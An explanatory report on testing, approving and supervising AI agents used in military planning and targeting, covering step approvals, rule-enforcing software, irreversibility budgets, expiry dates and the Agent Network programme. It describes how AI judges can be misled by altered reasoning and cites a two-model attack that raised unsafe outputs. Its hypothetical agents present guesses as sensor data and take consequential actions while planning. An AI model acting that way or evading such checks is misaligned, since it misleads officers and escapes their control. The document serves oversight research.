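| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know what kinds of input the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The system connects to a fixed set of tools and platforms | Agents can gain tools and subagents after approval |
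| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can alter behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents reorder their priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Each agent acts on whatever another agent has just written |
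| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | Agents are opaque, fast and numerous |

One of their scenarios shows why specifiability is a problem. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both proposals as "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one. Listing every unit and data feed wouldn't solve this, because the danger comes from how the agent combines them.

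In one scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and aircraft, which each watch officer inherits from the last. The agent passes on its own inferences without separating them from what the sensors observed, so after several watches an officer could easily mistake a guess for a radar contact. The system has not remained stable, but the usual rules don't require a new test because nobody has changed the software.

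Changes in an agent's objectives are just as hard to detect. An agent that reorders priorities because of new intelligence can produce the same output as one that has misunderstood the commander's intent.

Richard and colleagues illustrate composability with a planning system that has separate agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the three plans assume different timelines and positions for the same forces. Testing each agent alone can't reveal this fault, and the staff officers who used to notice such conflicts when they talked to one another no longer do that work. Combining systems can also create security problems. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone.

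The force-allocation agent also shows why supervision is difficult. It makes recommendations as fast as the situation changes, so the officer has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. Her approval rate alone wouldn't show whether she was still checking them, so Richard and colleagues want a record of when and why operators reject recommendations.

They inferred these weaknesses from how agents and testing methods work, and ran no experiments. They relied on public documents, so secret military programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The naval example is still persuasive, because an undeclared change won't trigger a new test if the rule requires one only after a declared change.

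### The narrower claims that testing might support

Richard and colleagues replace broad claims about an agent with ten narrower ones for specifiability, stability and composability. They highlight four kinds of evidence or limit that could support some of these claims once the methods mature: a bounded mission, checks on the agent's path, rules that software enforces, and a measured amount of variation between runs.

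A claim about a bounded mission might be that an agent can schedule fuel deliveries for one brigade using named sources. Developers of driverless cars similarly limit their claims by type of road, weather and speed. War is harder to describe in advance because an enemy tries to create situations that the description leaves out.

Testers judge the path by recording the agent's steps and checking them as well as the final answer. They might require the agent to confirm a delivery address before it dispatches a lorry, whatever words it uses. Reading thousands of these records is laborious, so developers have begun to use other AI models as judges. But a judge's verdict can change when the marking instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and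 colleagues consider AI judges better suited to choosing which records people should read than to certifying an agent.

Software can also enforce a rule each time the agent tries to act. If the rule is precise, this gives testers something definite to examine. For example, a program can check that an agent never sends a lorry across a closed bridge, but it can't check in the same way that the agent "supports the commander's intent".

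Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by giving it the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory. Suppose it chooses the same route in 18 of 20 runs before approval, but in only 12 of 20 a month later. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall this large about 3 per cent of the time, so the result justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the agent has changed. Many developers skip this measurement. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

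After finding a change, testers would also have to trace it to a cause, perhaps by altering one item in the agent's memory while keeping everything else the same. They would also need to show that corrections spread far enough. If a patrol withdraws a report that a bridge is closed, the agent may delete the report but keep a summary based on it, and a subagent may have its own copy. For groups of agents, testers can plant a known error in one message and track which agents repeat it and which catch it. Most of these methods are new, and nobody has validated them in military command.

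Richard and colleagues did not assess whether any claim about supervisability could be supported. Doing so would require experiments with operators, which were outside the practices they reviewed. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because testers can't judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is. The tests of reviewers in the previous section could provide some of this evidence. But an officer's detection rate in March is a poor guide to the same officer's rate in June if the agent makes different mistakes by then.

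### What approval of the final output misses

Suppose a commander asks an agent to propose a time to destroy an enemy supply bridge when no civilians will be on it. The agent produces this plan:

| Step | What the agent does | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find traffic data | Uses a count from the quietest month of the year | The source doesn't represent current traffic |
| 2. Estimate who will be there | Runs a tool that counts vehicles | Most people cross the bridge on foot |
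| 3. Allow for the curfew | Assumes that nobody crosses after 22:00 | The curfew ended last week |
| 4. Choose a time | Selects 22:30, when its estimate is lowest | Nothing, if the earlier steps are right |
| 5. Write the proposal | Recommends a strike at 22:30 with no civilians expected | Nothing, if the earlier steps are right |

An officer who sees only the proposal can check that the bridge is a military target, that the weapon suits it and that the aircraft is available. All of this may be correct. She might know that the curfew has ended, but the proposal gives her no reason to think about it.

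Longer plans are more likely to contain errors. If each of 12 steps has an independent 2 per cent chance of an error, about 22 per cent of plans will contain at least one. Some of these plans will still turn out well. For example, the bridge may happen to be empty at 22:30, and a tester who grades only results would then count a badly reasoned plan as a success.

Final approval also comes too late to prevent what the agent does while planning. The agent might send a surveillance drone to the bridge to improve its estimate. That could leave a nearby camp unwatched for an hour and warn the enemy of an attack. The officer can't undo either effect by rejecting the plan.

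### Approval at consequential steps

The tests for choosing critical stages also work for an agent's steps. In the bridge example, the officer could approve the sources and assumptions before the agent makes its estimate, then any drone movement, then the strike. The screen should show her the date of the traffic count, what the tool counts and the assumption about the curfew. A complete log would contain the same facts, but she probably wouldn't find them in time. If the agent later changes an assumption that she approved, it should have to ask for her approval again.

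Some limits can be enforced without a person. To use a tool, an agent sends a request, such as one to move a drone to the bridge. A separate program checks the request against written rules, then carries it out, blocks it or holds it for an officer. The rules might reject traffic counts more than 30 days old and hold any drone movement that would leave a camp unwatched. The agent must not be able to change the rules. This works for dates, places and permissions, but the program would miss the mistake about the curfew unless somebody had connected it to the current curfew order.

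Many small actions can do serious harm together even if each one satisfies the rules. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action receives a score from 0, for one that somebody can fully reverse, to 1, for one that nobody can. If *s* is the score of each action, the agent must stop and ask for new authority when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ B

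where *B* is the budget that the commander has set. The agent also has to show its planned actions in advance, with the amount of the budget they would use. At scheduled checkpoints it sends the operator a summary of its state, and if it misses one or nobody confirms it, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a shared budget of 25, so the group would have to stop when its members had used an average of just over 3 each. The shared budget is useful because it protects against agents that all stay within their own limits but together do too much.

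The proposal is untested, and someone would have to choose the scores. A budget also isn't enough for the most serious actions. With a limit of 5, an agent could take four completely irreversible actions without reaching the limit. Strikes therefore need separate approval, even when budget remains.

These approvals add a lot of work. Suppose agents produce 12 plans a day, each with 12 steps. An officer who spends ten minutes on each final proposal needs two hours. Approving all 144 steps at five minutes each would take her another 12 hours, whereas approving three steps per plan would take three. The agent also has to wait for her answers, and its information gets older in the meantime. The project should therefore use software rules for whatever a program can check, and reduce the number of plans if the remaining reviews exceed the testers' workload limits.

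US Army Cyber Command, which began developing AI agents for cyber work in April 2026, is trying to work out which of the agents' steps people can stop checking. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, an agent needs a job qualification before its first mission, and staff retrain it when it makes an error. A team of roughly ten handles the agents' training and technical needs. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people were still checking all the agents' work in October, and that the command planned to give agents more independence as they proved reliable.

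Expanding an agent's independence gradually is sensible because the command can compare the agent's work with a person's judgement before relying on the agent alone. But removing the person changes the system that the command approved. A record of good results under supervision may include errors that people corrected, so the command should count those corrections before it removes a check. It should also qualify the agent again after retraining, since the agent may have lost an ability.

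### Approval with an expiry date

An authority can set terms that make an approval end when its evidence becomes too old or too weak. For the agent that plans strikes on bridges, the approval might contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Propose strike times for bridges in one valley, with an officer's approval of sources, assumptions and each strike |
| Expiry | After 90 days or 200 plans, whichever comes first |
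| Triggers for an earlier review | A new model, tool, data source or subagent; a new kind of enemy deception; officers who reject fewer than 85 per cent of planted errors |
| Owner | A named officer outside the planning staff, who can suspend the agent and has money for new tests |
| What happens at expiry | The software stops sending proposals, and staff plan by hand |

The triggers cover changes that somebody can recognise, and the expiry date covers those that nobody has noticed, such as a memory that has slowly filled with outdated reports. The owner makes sure that a trigger leads to action, because a warning on a shared screen can easily be ignored when no one is responsible for it.

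Richard and colleagues argue that approval of an agent has to be "a continuing act", because some of the evidence can come only from its use. They suggest that a measured change in behaviour should reopen the approval, an idea that draws on aviation and nuclear power. They say its main weakness is that nobody yet knows how large a change should lead to a new test, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. A trigger that is too sensitive will produce constant reviews, which officers will learn to dismiss. If it is too lax, the agent may do harm before it is reviewed.

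An expiry date can also cause trouble if it falls during an offensive, because the commander will want to extend the approval and the authority may agree without looking at any new evidence. It would be better to begin the tests several weeks before the date. If the tests run late, the authority could allow a short extension for less dangerous work, such as finding traffic data, while officers choose the strike times themselves.

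An apparently simpler option is to freeze the system, keeping the exact version that appraisers tested and forbidding all changes. For the vehicle classifier, this keeps test results relevant for longer and lets investigators know which software was running on a given day. But the weather, the enemy and the operators' habits still change, and a strict freeze prevents the unit from repairing a known fault or security weakness.

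Freezing is even less suitable for an agent with a memory. If the naval agent returned to its original state before every watch, it would forget the ships it had been following, and the navy would lose the main benefit of having it. One compromise is to freeze the parts that act and let only the memory change. This limits what the agent can do, although a false memory could still lead it to misuse a permitted action.

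Another option is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. A growing difference shows that accumulated memory has changed the agent's behaviour, but not which answer is better. The agent in service may avoid a bridge because the bridge's collapse is recorded in its memory, while the copy still sends lorries across it. Somebody has to examine the differences, which adds to the review load. The comparison also misses errors that both agents make, which is one reason to keep the expiry date even when their answers agree.

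### The Agent Network programme

The United States has promised testing and oversight for Agent Network, its programme of intelligence-scanning agents. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published on 25 June 2026, the agents will give commanders options within seconds. The department's chief digital and AI office leads the programme with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Agent Network builds on technology from Palantir and Lumbra.

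In its announcement, the department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises to continue testing and oversight throughout development and fielding. Continuing them during fielding is sensible because the software may change after its first approval.

However, the announcement contains no test results or pass marks, and doesn't name the testers. Nor does it say what would lead to a new appraisal or who could suspend the agents. Outsiders can therefore learn from it what the department has undertaken to do, but not whether the department is doing it. The commitment about commanders also doesn't specify how much they see of the sources and assumptions behind each option. A commander could make every final decision and still choose among options that all depend on the same outdated report.

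In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network described enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents. But the official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and thought it would be nearly impossible to govern them all. The department could give every agent an owner and an expiry date when somebody creates it, and have software switch it off if nobody renews the approval. Agents built for a single task and then forgotten would stop running, which would leave testers more time for the ones that help to choose targets.
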